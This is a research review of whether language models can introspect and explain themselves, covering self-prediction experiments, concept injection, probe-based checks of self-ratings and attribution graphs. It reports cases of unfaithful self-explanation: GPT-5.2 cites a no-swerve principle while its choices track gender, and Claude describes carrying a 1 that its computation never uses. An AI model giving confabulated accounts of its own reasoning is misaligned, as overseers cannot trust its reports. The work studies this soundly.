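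For behaviour of this kind, the explanations that two Qwen models gave without special training did not help any of five observers, who could already read the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the different tasks may explain why Mayne and colleagues found a benefit. This seems likely, because people rarely think of a show's position in a list as a reason for choosing it, whereas high cholesterol is an obvious reason to suspect heart disease.

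### A principle that failed when the genders changed

One of the car dilemmas shows how a misleading explanation can still be informative. A car with failed brakes can either continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that both options would kill four people and that staying on course is generally better than swerving into people. In the counterfactual, the women were in the car and the men were crossing, and GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same reversal.

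The stated principle against swerving implies the same choice in both versions, because the swap changed neither the number of deaths nor which option involved swerving. It therefore predicts only the first answer and cannot be the rule that decided both cases. If the reversal was not due to chance, it must have come from the genders, which GPT-5.2's explanation did not mention as a reason. GPT-5.2 spared the women both times, so a rule of sparing women would predict both answers.

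The evidence about gender comes from the two choices, not the explanation. But the explanation implied a definite prediction that was wrong, which shows it left out something that mattered. A vaguer explanation, such as that the model had weighed all the ethical considerations, would have fit either choice and revealed less.

The principle may still have had some influence. In the original version, avoiding a swerve and sparing the women both favoured continuing, so GPT-5.2 may have relied on both and mentioned only one. An investigator could test this by making all eight people men. If the model then usually continued, the principle would have some weight when gender is not a factor.

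The reversals could plausibly be due to chance, because Mayne and colleagues collected only one answer from each model for each version of the dilemma. A model that chose at random would reverse its choice in half of such pairs, and GPT-5.2 described its choice in another dilemma as arbitrary. The fact that two models reversed on the same question is only slight evidence against chance, since the researchers picked this example from thousands of cases.

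Asking GPT-5.2 each version 50 times would show whether gender affected its choice. If it continued in 45 runs of the original and 5 runs of the swapped version, gender would clearly have made a difference. If it continued in 27 and 24, the choice would be nearly random, and the explanation would be wrong in another way, because it attributed the choice to a principle.

### Can an outsider do as well?

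An explanation can help an observer predict a model's behaviour without containing information available only to the model. To show privileged access, the model has to predict its own behaviour better than an outsider who has the same evidence about that behaviour.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, set up this contest with predictions instead of explanations. They asked models to predict, without a chain of thought, things such as the second character of their reply to a given prompt, or whether they would choose the option that makes more money. Before training, the models' predictions were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, trained a different model on the same kind of examples, and tested both on new types of prompt.

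Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4 percent of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6 percent of the time. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the advantage did not come from one model being more capable. It also did not come from the other model having too little training, because GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35 percent with more training.

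In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 percent. This is some evidence of grounding, since the reports shifted with the behaviour they described.

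Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. If a model is asked for the second character of its reply to "Near the summits of Mount", it might internally compute "Fuji" and then report the "u". This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of longer replies, such as the main character's name in a story they would write, which they probably could not work out before producing a token.

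Mayne and colleagues tested explanations more directly by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. Observers still predicted the model's behavior slightly better with its own explanation, which gave a normalized gain 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, depending on the family. The substitutes achieved 88 to 95 percent of the gain from the model's own explanations, so most of the benefit did not depend on privileged access.

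One example suggests where the rest came from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised that she was new to the company, and Claude emphasised that her salary was low for her age and education. In the counterfactual, she had a higher degree and had been at the company longer. GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Claude did not. All five observers predicted each model's new answer correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's.

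But the substitute was Claude's account of its own decision, not an outsider's attempt to explain GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.2 may have a general tendency to treat new employees as likely to leave, which affects both its answers and its explanations. An outsider could have inferred this tendency from a few dozen of GPT-5.2's earlier decisions. A fairer test would give the outsider those decisions and ask it to explain GPT-5.2's answer.

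Karvonen and colleagues found no privileged access when they gave models equal training to predict themselves or another model. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether an edit to a prompt would substantially change how often a behaviour occurred. Each model trained on 23,944 examples about itself, and a separate copy trained on the same number about the other model. On new behaviour, the model trained to predict the other did as well as the model trained to predict itself. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training and saw only the conversation, did about as well as either or slightly better.

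### A stricter standard for privileged access

A model may predict its own behavior better than other models do just because they differ from it. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) raises this objection to the experiments with Llama and GPT-4o. It argues that a model should have to predict its own behavior better than a nearly identical model does.

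They gave 21 open models pairs of sentences that differed in a small grammatical detail, and measured each model's preference directly from the probabilities it assigned to the sentences:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

The researchers also asked the models in words which sentence was better or whether a sentence was acceptable. If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match another model's. But its answers will also match a similar model's probabilities fairly well, and some of the models differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. After accounting for similarity, the researchers found no additional match between a model's answers and its own probabilities.

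This standard rules out any advantage that comes only from resemblance, but it may also miss real access. If two models assign nearly the same probabilities, a model that reads its own perfectly will give reports that match the other's almost as well. The question is also about English, not the model, so a model with access to its probabilities could still answer from what it has learned about grammar. The experiment is therefore better evidence that asking is a poor way to measure a model's grammatical preferences than that the model has no access to them.

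In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) also require introspection to be more reliable than any process that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They compare a model that infers its state from its own output to a patient who reads a thermometer and reports a fever. The report is correct and was caused by the fever, but anyone else could have read the thermometer.

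In one experiment, four models each wrote a sentence and judged from it whether their sampling temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" when asked for a crazy sentence and "low" when asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and no better than chance. A model does not receive the temperature as an input, but it could in principle detect from its own token probabilities that sampling kept picking improbable tokens. The models showed no sign of using this information, which an outside reader of the sentence would not have.

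Applied strictly, this definition may exclude even the successes of Llama and GPT-4o. A third party with access to the model could give it the prompt and look at the second character of the reply, which takes little computation and is more reliable. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves their tasks with no practical use.

### Why the contests have different winners

The studies asked for different kinds of self-knowledge and used different outsiders:

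| What the contest concerned | Outside competitor | Advantage for the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| A property of a short reply | A different model trained on its replies | 13 to 17 points of accuracy for Llama and GPT-4o |
| Its answer to a nearby case | Another model's explanation of the same answer | 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalized gain |
| The effect of editing a prompt | A different model trained on the same examples | None found |
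| Its preference between two sentences | Nearly identical models | None found |
| Its sampling temperature | Another model reading the same sentence | None found |

Self-simulation explains much of this pattern. A model can produce a one-word reply internally and report something about it, but to judge the effect of editing a prompt, it would have to simulate how often a behaviour appears in long replies to both versions. Binder and colleagues found a similar limit in their own study. When Llama predicted whether it would give in to pressure, for example by changing its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", it was right 74.5 percent of the time. GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour slightly better, at 76.5 percent.

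In contrast, Li and colleagues, who trained models to explain their own computations, did find privileged access when the task was to predict the effect of a planted hint. They used the same two models as Karvonen and colleagues, who offer two possible reasons for the disagreement. The effect may be fragile, or more varied behaviour may require more training examples before a model's private information gives it an advantage. Training on increasing amounts of the same data would test the second explanation. If it is correct, the model's advantage over the outsider should eventually appear and grow.

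The differences in design therefore explain most of the disagreement. The evidence supports privileged access to what a model is about to say in a simple case, but gives much less support for access to why the model says it. All these comparisons also gave the outsider relevant text to read, unlike concept injection, which changes a model's activations while leaving the text the same.

### Prediction without a description of the process

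A model that predicted itself perfectly might still be unable to describe how it works. If it simulates its reply and reads off the "u" in "Fuji", its prediction depends on the process that produces the reply but contains no information about why that process leads to Fuji. Similarly, people can imagine being offered a job and realise they would turn it down, without knowing why.

An explanation from outside the model can also be useful without describing the model's internal process. Karvonen and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B misjudged the range of a short computer function in 26 of 30 responses. After their investigating model renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30. A programmer can use the explanation that the names misled Gemma to decide what to change and to predict what will happen. But the explanation doesn't describe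 any step inside the network, and Karvonen and colleagues say that their explanations are claims about behaviour.

An accurate explanation can also be useless for prediction. GPT-5.2 described its choice in the other dilemma as arbitrary. Even if that was accurate, an observer who believed it would still have to guess the next answer. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their measure whether such an explanation is faithful.

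A failed prediction is often more informative about the process than a successful one. If an explanation clearly implies one answer and the model reliably gives another, the stated rule did not produce that answer. A successful prediction may only mean that the explanation is a good summary of what the model tends to do. As an invented example, suppose observers would predict correctly 85 percent of the time from a description of the real process and 80 percent of the time from a good summary. A correct prediction then favours the description by a likelihood ratio of 0.85 / 0.80, or about 1.06. Investigators need cases where the two imply different answers to tell them apart, such as the executive on a very low salary.

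## Can a model detect and report its own internal states?

A model can predict its own behaviour without access to the processing behind it, and Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that such access is impossible. He points out that when a user asks a model to explain an output, the process that writes the explanation is "simply another execution of the language model". If the activations behind the output are no longer available to that process, the explanation cannot reflect them. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside the output they explain. He thinks they can still help users think critically about an answer.

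The conclusion follows only if the activations are unavailable. A model cannot look up its training data, but within a conversation it can draw on much of its earlier processing through attention. At each layer, the model computes and stores two vectors, a key and a value, from each token's activations. When it processes a later token, it computes a query vector and compares it with the stored keys. It then adds up the stored values, giving more weight to those whose keys best match the query.

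A new conversation starts with nothing stored. If a user pastes in an old answer and asks for an explanation, the model computes new keys and values from the pasted text. It cannot recover anything about the original processing that this text does not determine.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested whether a model can detect an earlier change to its own activations. They added a vector representing a concept, such as cats or death, to the middle layers of a Qwen model while it processed a fixed opening exchange. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether they had injected a concept. The text was the same with or without the injection, so the model could detect the difference only from its stored keys and values. When they asked without further explanation, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3 percent after an injection and 0.2 percent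 otherwise. When they also gave it a document explaining how a model might access its earlier activations, these probabilities rose to 39.9 and 0.8 percent.

This shows that stored activations can affect a later report, but not that they affect ordinary explanations. The effect also depends heavily on the prompt. The same document lowered a larger Llama model's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent, which is worse than guessing. A model's denial is also weak evidence. The logit lens showed a strong "yes" signal in the Qwen model's later layers, but the signal mostly faded in the last two or three layers before the output.

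### What should count as introspection?

Lindsey's third criterion for an introspective report, after accuracy and grounding, is internality, which means that the state must influence the report inside the network rather than through text the model has already written. If a model's last three answers all mention the sea, it can infer from them that something is making it write about the sea. A report based on that inference would not meet the criterion, because it relies on text that anyone could read.

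The fourth criterion, metacognitive representation, requires the model to register something about its state before reporting it. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it is likely to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and add "love" because that is now the most probable word. The report is accurate and the stimulation caused it, but the model need not have recognised anything before it finished the sentence. Lindsey therefore asks the model whether it notices an unexpected thought. Being more likely to say "love" does not by itself lead the model to answer "yes", so that answer requires some further step. He acknowledges that this is only indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation.

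*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a lighter definition, under which a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. In one example, Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and then said it had read the poem aloud several times while revising it. The model could not have done this, and its account probably imitates what human writers say about their work, so the report is not introspective.

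In their other example, an older Gemini model running at a low temperature judged that its temperature was low because its answers had been consistent and unadventurous. Comșa and Shanahan count this as minimal introspection, since the temperature affected the text the model based its conclusion on. The report would fail Lindsey's internality criterion. The success may also be fragile, since Song and colleagues later found models no better than chance at judging their own temperature. Comșa and Shanahan's lighter definition is enough for someone who only wants a report that depends on the state, but Lindsey's criteria matter when the report has to give readers information they could not get from the text.

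### Injecting a concept

Lindsey's main test, concept injection, changes the activations while leaving the text alone. To make a vector for bread, he records the activations at one layer just before the model responds to "Tell me about bread". He then subtracts the average activations for the same request about other words, which leaves a vector v for what is specific to bread. Next, he gives the model a prompt explaining that researchers can inject thoughts into its network, and asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about. From just before the question until the end of the answer, he adds the vector to the activations h at the chosen layer:

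h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the injection. Control trials use the same question without an injection. Another language model judges the answers. To count as a success, an answer must be coherent, report an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and name the concept correctly.

With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials. None of the Claude models in regular use reported an injected thought in 100 control trials. Injection worked best about two-thirds of the way through the layers, at a strength of 2 or 4. At lower strengths, the model usually denied noticing anything. At higher strengths, it wrote about the injected concept, such as poetry, instead of reporting a thought about it. When Lindsey injected "amphitheaters" at a later layer, the model first denied having an injected thought, then reversed its answer after noticing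 the odd word in its own output, which fails the internality criterion.

Lindsey also tested some simpler explanations. Injection did not increase the rate of "yes" answers to unrelated questions, which suggests that it does not just make the model say yes to anything. To check whether the model claimed to detect a thought so that it could talk about the concept, Lindsey used a prompt that invited it to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model still succeeded in 18 percent of 50 trials. These results support the model's claim to detect a thought and its naming of the concept, but not the rest of its answer, such as a remark that the thought feels intense, which may be confabulated.

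### When is an unreliable reporter useful?

A success rate of 20 percent sounds poor, but the usefulness of a report also depends on how often the model gives it when nothing has happened. An alarm that misses most fires but never goes off without one cannot reassure anybody by staying silent, yet anyone who hears it should leave the building. Researchers who study signal detection therefore measure two rates, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate:

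P(model reports an injection | injection)

P(model reports an injection | no injection)

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, measured both rates for three versions of Google's Gemma 3 27B. The base version had only been through pretraining, and the standard version is the finished assistant. For the third, the researchers removed a direction in the standard version's activations that leads it to refuse requests, because they suspected models learn to deny having thoughts in a similar way. The last two columns of the table give the likelihood ratios calculated from these rates.

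| Version | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Ratio for "yes" | Ratio for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% | 0.93–0.99 | 1.01–1.05 |
| Standard | 10.8% | 0% | Very high | 0.89 |
| Refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 8.7 | 0.39 |

The base version reports far more of the injections than the standard version does, but it claims to detect one just as often when there is none, so its reports are uninformative. A "yes" from the standard version is strong evidence of an injection, but a "no" is very weak evidence against one. Removing the refusal direction makes both answers informative.

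How far to trust a "yes" also depends on how common injections are. If half of all trials contain one, about 90 percent of the third version's positive reports are correct. If 10 in 1,000 trials do, the third version detects about 6 of them and raises about 72 false alarms, so about 8 percent of its positive reports are correct. The standard version raised no false alarms in 100 control trials, but a true false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would usually produce none in that many trials. With injections that rare, that rate would make about half of its positive reports wrong.

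Macar and colleagues also tested saved versions of the open model OLMo 3.1 32B to find when in training the ability appears. After training on example dialogues, the model still raised many false alarms and could not distinguish injections from control trials. It began to distinguish them after a stage that trained it to favour the better of two answers. This stage reduced the false-alarm rate to about zero, and the effect did not depend on any particular subject in the training data.

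### How an injection leads to a report

The same study found components inside Gemma that promote the answer "no". These components, which the researchers call gates, are most active when there is no injection. An injection activates many other components in earlier layers. Each contributes a little evidence, and together they suppress the gates, which makes the model more likely to answer "yes".

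When the researchers restored the gates to their normal activity during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. When they copied the suppressed gate activity into runs without an injection, the model falsely claimed to detect one in up to 25.1 percent of cases. The model's reports of injections therefore depend causally on the gates. Restoring the gates had much less effect on the model's ability to name the concept. When the answer already began with "yes", the rate of correct names fell from 57.7 to 46.2 percent.

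*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) uses a test that needs no judge. The researchers inject a concept at one of ten labelled tokens in the prompt, or at none. The model has to give the label of the affected token or answer "none", and only its first output token counts, so it cannot draw on anything it has already written. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters found the right position in 44 to 66 percent of trials with an injection, compared with 10 percent for guessing among the ten. They correctly answered "none" in 63 to 89 percent of trials without an injection.

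Concept selection raised these averages, because the researchers used the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. The results also depended on the labels. When the labels were digits in a random order, the Llama model named a position in about 87 percent of trials with no injection.

Zou and colleagues traced the answers to two small groups of attention heads. The first group, of 32 heads, mainly affects whether the model reports a position at all. The second group, of one or two heads in a later layer, mainly affects which position it names. They copied the first group's output from a run with an injection at one position, and the second group's output from a run with an injection at another. The models named the position from the second group's run in about 38 to 40 percent of trials and the position from the first group's run in 3 to 5 percent.

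### An injected thought or just something odd?

In Lindsey's design, every injection also puts the model in an unusual state. A model could therefore succeed by detecting that something is odd, even if it can't tell that someone has altered its activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) separates these two abilities by adding trials with a "gaslight prompt", which tells the model that it is obsessed with some concept and that everything it wants to say relates to that concept. In these trials, the researchers don't alter the activations.

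When the only options were an injected thought or nothing unusual, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often labelled the gaslight trials, in which the prompt manipulated the model, as injections. The researchers then added prompt manipulation as a third option. Llama did little better than chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also failed to distinguish injection from prompt manipulation.

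For these models, the result defeats the claim that their reports specifically track tampering with their activations. The researchers could not test Lindsey's Claude model because it is not accessible outside Anthropic. But the text is identical in Lindsey's injection and control trials, so the reports still depend on an internal state that can't be read from the text. A gaslight prompt also changes the activations, because the model computes them from the text, and may cause much the same preoccupation as an injection. A model could correctly detect that preoccupation without being able to tell where it came from. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor of internal states might be unable to identify their source.

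They also argue that introspection in a strong sense requires second-order computation, meaning that the model must represent something about its own representations. Their counterexample is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could be reliable without monitoring the state as such. No measure of accuracy can rule out that a model's reports come from a rule like this, so strong introspection in models remains unproven. But an investigator who only wants to know whether the activations were unusual could still rely on the rule.

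Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change is a form of introspection if the report meets Lindsey's criteria, so this part of the dispute is mostly about the word "introspection". Their experiments also rule out some crude forms of detection. Models could not find the position when the injected vectors were random but the same size as the concept vectors, so the size of a change is not enough. Accuracy also stayed low when the concept word itself was placed at one of the ten positions with no injection. But an out-of-place word is less strange than an instruction to be obsessed, so this does not answer the gaslight result.

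Singh and colleagues make a different objection to experiments in which models learn to predict labels derived from the models' own activations. In one of these, the model is given short descriptions of actions, each labelled according to the model's activations, and must label new ones. Small classifiers given only the representations of the input words, before any layer had processed them, did at least as well as the model. When the researchers replaced the labels with ones unrelated to the meaning of the text, the model's accuracy dropped to little better than that of always choosing the more common label.

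Success on these tasks therefore does not demonstrate privileged access, since the input was enough to predict the labels. The result does not show that models lack such access, because the replacement labels followed an arbitrary direction in the activations, and a model might be able to report some directions but not others. The objection also does not apply to concept injection, which Singh and colleagues agree satisfies the privileged-access condition by design.

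### Detecting without identifying

A model may detect an injection without identifying the injected concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. At the best layer for detection, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 percent of coherent answers, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9 percent at any layer. Llama's highest rates were 31.7 percent for detection and 12.9 percent for naming the concept. Neither model falsely reported an injection in its control trials, though there were only 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

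"Apple" made up 74.8 percent of Qwen's wrong guesses about the injected concept and was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the researchers had injected. This looks like real detection of an injected concept, followed by confabulation about what it was.

Three further experiments suggest that detection and identification are separate. In the first, replacing the model's opening reply of "Ok" with the injected concept word increased correct identification more than detection at every layer. In the second, the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often when the injection had been in the middle or later layers. In the third, Qwen's wrong guesses at the concept appeared after about 12 words, and correct ones after about 15 to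 43, depending on the layer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the correct names come from the injection's continuing influence on what the model writes.

Given that explanation, a correct name doesn't prove that the model read the content of its own state. But it can still be evidence of what the researchers injected. Qwen would presumably seldom say "volcano" unless something had made that word more likely, so the answer points to the injected concept even if the model recognised nothing. The guess "apple" is almost no evidence, because Qwen gives it for all kinds of injected concepts.

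Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found more information about content after the injection had ended. They gave their Qwen model a list of nine concepts and read its choice with the logit lens at a late layer. With the best prompt, it identified programming almost every time and death in 89 percent of trials, but never cats or bread. Lederman and Mahowald object that the injection may have left the concept more probable in the stored activations without the model recognising it. The experiment shows that the content persists and can affect an answer. This is enough for grounding, but it doesn't establish whether the model meets Lindsey's fourth criterion.

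Tests of detection also need better controls than unrelated questions. Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen whether the researchers had injected a thought into a different model. At many layers, an injection made Qwen answer yes to this as often as to the question about itself, so its reports there are not evidence of introspection. At other layers, Qwen answered yes clearly more often to the question about itself. But even with one of these better settings, in 29 percent of trials Qwen answered that it felt as though it had hands. When asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, it answered yes in 16.3 percent of coherent answers. Both rates were lower than the rate for the question about its own injected thought, so these controls weaken the evidence for detection but do not remove it.

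### Asking for a number

Injected concepts are artificial states, and developers more often want to know about states that arise in conversation. They sometimes ask a model to rate its own wellbeing or confidence, but they cannot tell from ratings alone, such as those in Szeider's experiment with the relief tool, whether the state has changed or only the answer. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared such ratings with separate measurements of the activations.

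Researchers studied happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. For each state, they trained a probe on the difference between a model's activations when it followed opposite instructions, such as to be happy or sad. They then measured the states in 100 conversations per model. After every reply, they asked the model to rate its state from 0 to 9 in a separate copy of the conversation.

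Pushing the activations along a probe's direction changed the corresponding rating as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state. Reversing the push, at equal strength, changed the ratings by 0.9 to 2.1 points on average across the models, with the higher ratings in the expected direction. The ratings are therefore at least partly grounded in the activations.

The ratings distinguish poorly between different states. Each rating was most closely associated with its own probe in only 9 of the 32 combinations, when chance would give about 8 if all four probes were equally good. The associations favoured the right probe somewhat more than when the researchers shuffled the probes, so the ratings were slightly specific. But in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the happiness rating followed the probe for interest far more closely than the one for happiness. The ratings also changed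 little when the question was about the user's state instead of the model's. A rise in a happiness rating may therefore reflect a change in the activations without showing that happiness changed.

Asking the question also changed the activations. The probe scores shifted by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the start of the next reply in the original conversation. A question about the length of the previous reply caused a shift of the same size, so the effect was not specific to asking for a rating of a feeling. Asking the question in a copy of the conversation leaves the original unchanged, but the rating still comes from the copy, whose state the question has changed.

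As a result, the ratings were weak evidence of the model's state before the question. Where an association was clear, the probe score from the preceding reply explained only 2.0 percent of the variation in ratings, compared with 13.6 percent for the score just before the model answered. Some of this difference is expected, because the model computes its rating from the activations at that last position. But over the conversations, the probe scores for happiness, interest and focus fell on average while the ratings rose, so an investigator who relied on the ratings would have got the direction of the change wrong. Larger models were no better at reporting the earlier state or at distinguishing one state from another.

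The probes are also only estimates of what the researchers mean by happiness or interest. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) avoids this problem by training models to report internal states that have exact values. Some models have layers containing many small sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Geiping asks such a model which expert a given layer ranked highest for a particular word. A guess among 256 experts would rarely be right, and anyone with access to the activations can check the answer.

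He calls this ability proprioception, after the sense that tells people where their limbs are, and distinguishes it from introspection. He reports that models can learn it for several kinds of internal state without losing other abilities. Perez and Long had proposed that training a model on checkable questions about itself might make its answers to uncheckable ones more reliable. But a model could learn to name the right expert and still give happiness ratings as unspecific as before.

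## Can a self-explanation be checked against the mechanism it describes?

An account of how a model reached an answer is harder to check than a report of which expert a layer ranked highest, because the investigator first has to work out the model's steps without relying on its explanation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for a simple sum in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

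### Two routes to 95

The researchers traced the computation with an attribution graph, a diagram of how parts of a network influenced one another in producing a particular output. A diagram of individual neurons would be unreadable, because most neurons respond to many unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, therefore introduces a replacement model, which approximates parts of the original with components that are easier to interpret. These components, called features, are each active on relatively few texts, and many correspond to something a person can name. The replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. Each node in the graph is a feature active on the prompt, and each arrow is the influence of one feature on another. The researchers remove minor nodes and group similar ones by hand.

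The graph for 36 + 59 has two parallel routes. One estimates the size of the answer. In this route, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. The other route handles only the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5, much like an entry in a memorised addition table. Together the routes give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

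Neither of the model's two routes to the sum carries a 1. Lindsey and colleagues found the same features when they traced the answer in the conversation where the model gave its explanation, so it had not switched to the school method there. The explanation was right that the 6 and the 9 mattered, but wrong about the rest. The researchers point out that the model learned to add through whatever changes to the network improved its predictions, but learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, where people carry the 1. It would presumably give this explanation whichever method it used, so the explanation is almost no evidence of the method.

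This doesn't show that every self-explanation comes from imitation alone. In another experiment, the researchers suggested different answers to mathematics problems. On one problem, the model's chain of thought always arrived at the suggested answer. On another, which required the square root of 64, it wrote 8 whatever they suggested, and the researchers regard this reasoning as faithful.

### Changing a step to see whether it mattered

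An attribution graph describes a replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. The replacement model doesn't reproduce the original's activations exactly, and the graph includes the differences as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The replacement model also copies the original's attention patterns without explaining them. To test a graph, researchers have to intervene on the original model.

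The researchers did this with the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

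Interventions are the standard test because a network can contain information it doesn't use. Finding Texas in the activations would show only that the information was there, while the change to Sacramento shows that the answer depended on it. A self-explanation can be tested the same way. If a model explains that it first worked out which state Dallas is in, then changing the state inside the network should change the capital. The explanation would still be incomplete, because the graph also has a direct route from Dallas to Austin.

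Even a successful intervention has to be interpreted carefully, because the technique holds activations in the earlier layers at chosen values, so some of the effects in those layers agree with the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. They also estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that even the successful graphs capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

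A graph is therefore better at confirming a step than at ruling one out. The evidence that the model uses the last-digit route is strong. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model used the same feature, the one for 6 and 9, to predict the publication year, 1995, apparently by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The evidence that the model never carries a 1 is weaker, since a carry could in principle happen in a part of the network that the graph leaves out.

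In a medical example, the model's explanation agreed with the mechanism. The researchers described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper abdomen, and asked which one other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances and explained that the case looked like preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt did not contain that word, but features for preeclampsia were active before the model answered. When the researchers suppressed these features, the most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, which points to a disorder of the bile system.

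The explanation was accurate, but it may not have been grounded. Medical texts connect these symptoms with preeclampsia, so a model could have given the same explanation without access to what produced its answer.

### Preferences that no textbook describes

To rule out the possibility that a model is repeating human explanations, researchers need to ask it about something it could not have learned from them. Plunkett, Morris and colleagues designed such a test in *Self-Interpretability* (2025). They trained models to make choices for fictional characters according to randomly generated preferences that the training examples never stated. They concluded that the models could describe these preferences and that further training improved the descriptions.

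Atkinson and colleagues, who include Plunkett, used this design for the experiment with hidden product preferences. They gave each of 100 characters a weight between −100 and 100 for each of five product attributes. If pᵢ is the weight for attribute i and xᵢ is the product's value for it, the product's score is:

U(x) = Σ pᵢ × (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

The fraction shows where the value falls between the lowest and highest possible values. The researchers trained a model to choose the product with the higher score. They then estimated the weights behind its choices and compared them with the weights the model stated, averaged over 24 separate conversations.

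In both saved versions of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the choices followed the hidden weights closely, but only the later version's reports matched its choices, with a correlation of 0.83 instead of 0.25. Common sense could not have supplied these weights, because they were random. (It probably does explain why most of the models' reports were somewhat accurate before this training, since it could shape both the choices and the reports.)

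The smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well, but did not learn to report their weights accurately. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models' reports even correlated negatively with their choices after training, which the researchers could not explain.

The late improvement may be due to where the network stores the preferences. When the researchers removed the trained changes layer by layer, they found that the later version of the large model depended on layers about five or six places earlier in the network. They suggest that the existing machinery for putting information into words can use the preferences only if they are available early enough. An experiment with the 14-billion-parameter model supports this. The model could not report accurately when they trained all 40 of its layers, but its reports were much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

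### Do choices and reports have a common source?

Atkinson and colleagues then looked for a sign of grounding that did not depend on the reports' content. They trained small additions to the network, called adapters, each for a single new character. In each of 32 pairs, they trained both adapters on the same data but built one on the early version of the model and the other on the later version. Both chose well, but only the one on the later version gave accurate reports.

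For each adapter, the researchers estimated how much every part contributed to the choices, which gave a list of scores a, and how much it contributed to the reports, which gave a list b. They compared the two with cosine similarity:

attribution similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The average was 0.34 for the adapters with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others. Contributions to the reports peaked at layer 38 in both groups. Contributions to the choices also peaked at layer 38 for the adapters with accurate reports, but at layer 49 for the others.

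These scores only approximate the effect of an intervention, so the researchers also switched off most of each adapter. They kept the parts that mattered most for one task and tested them on the other. The adapters with accurate reports needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the full effect.

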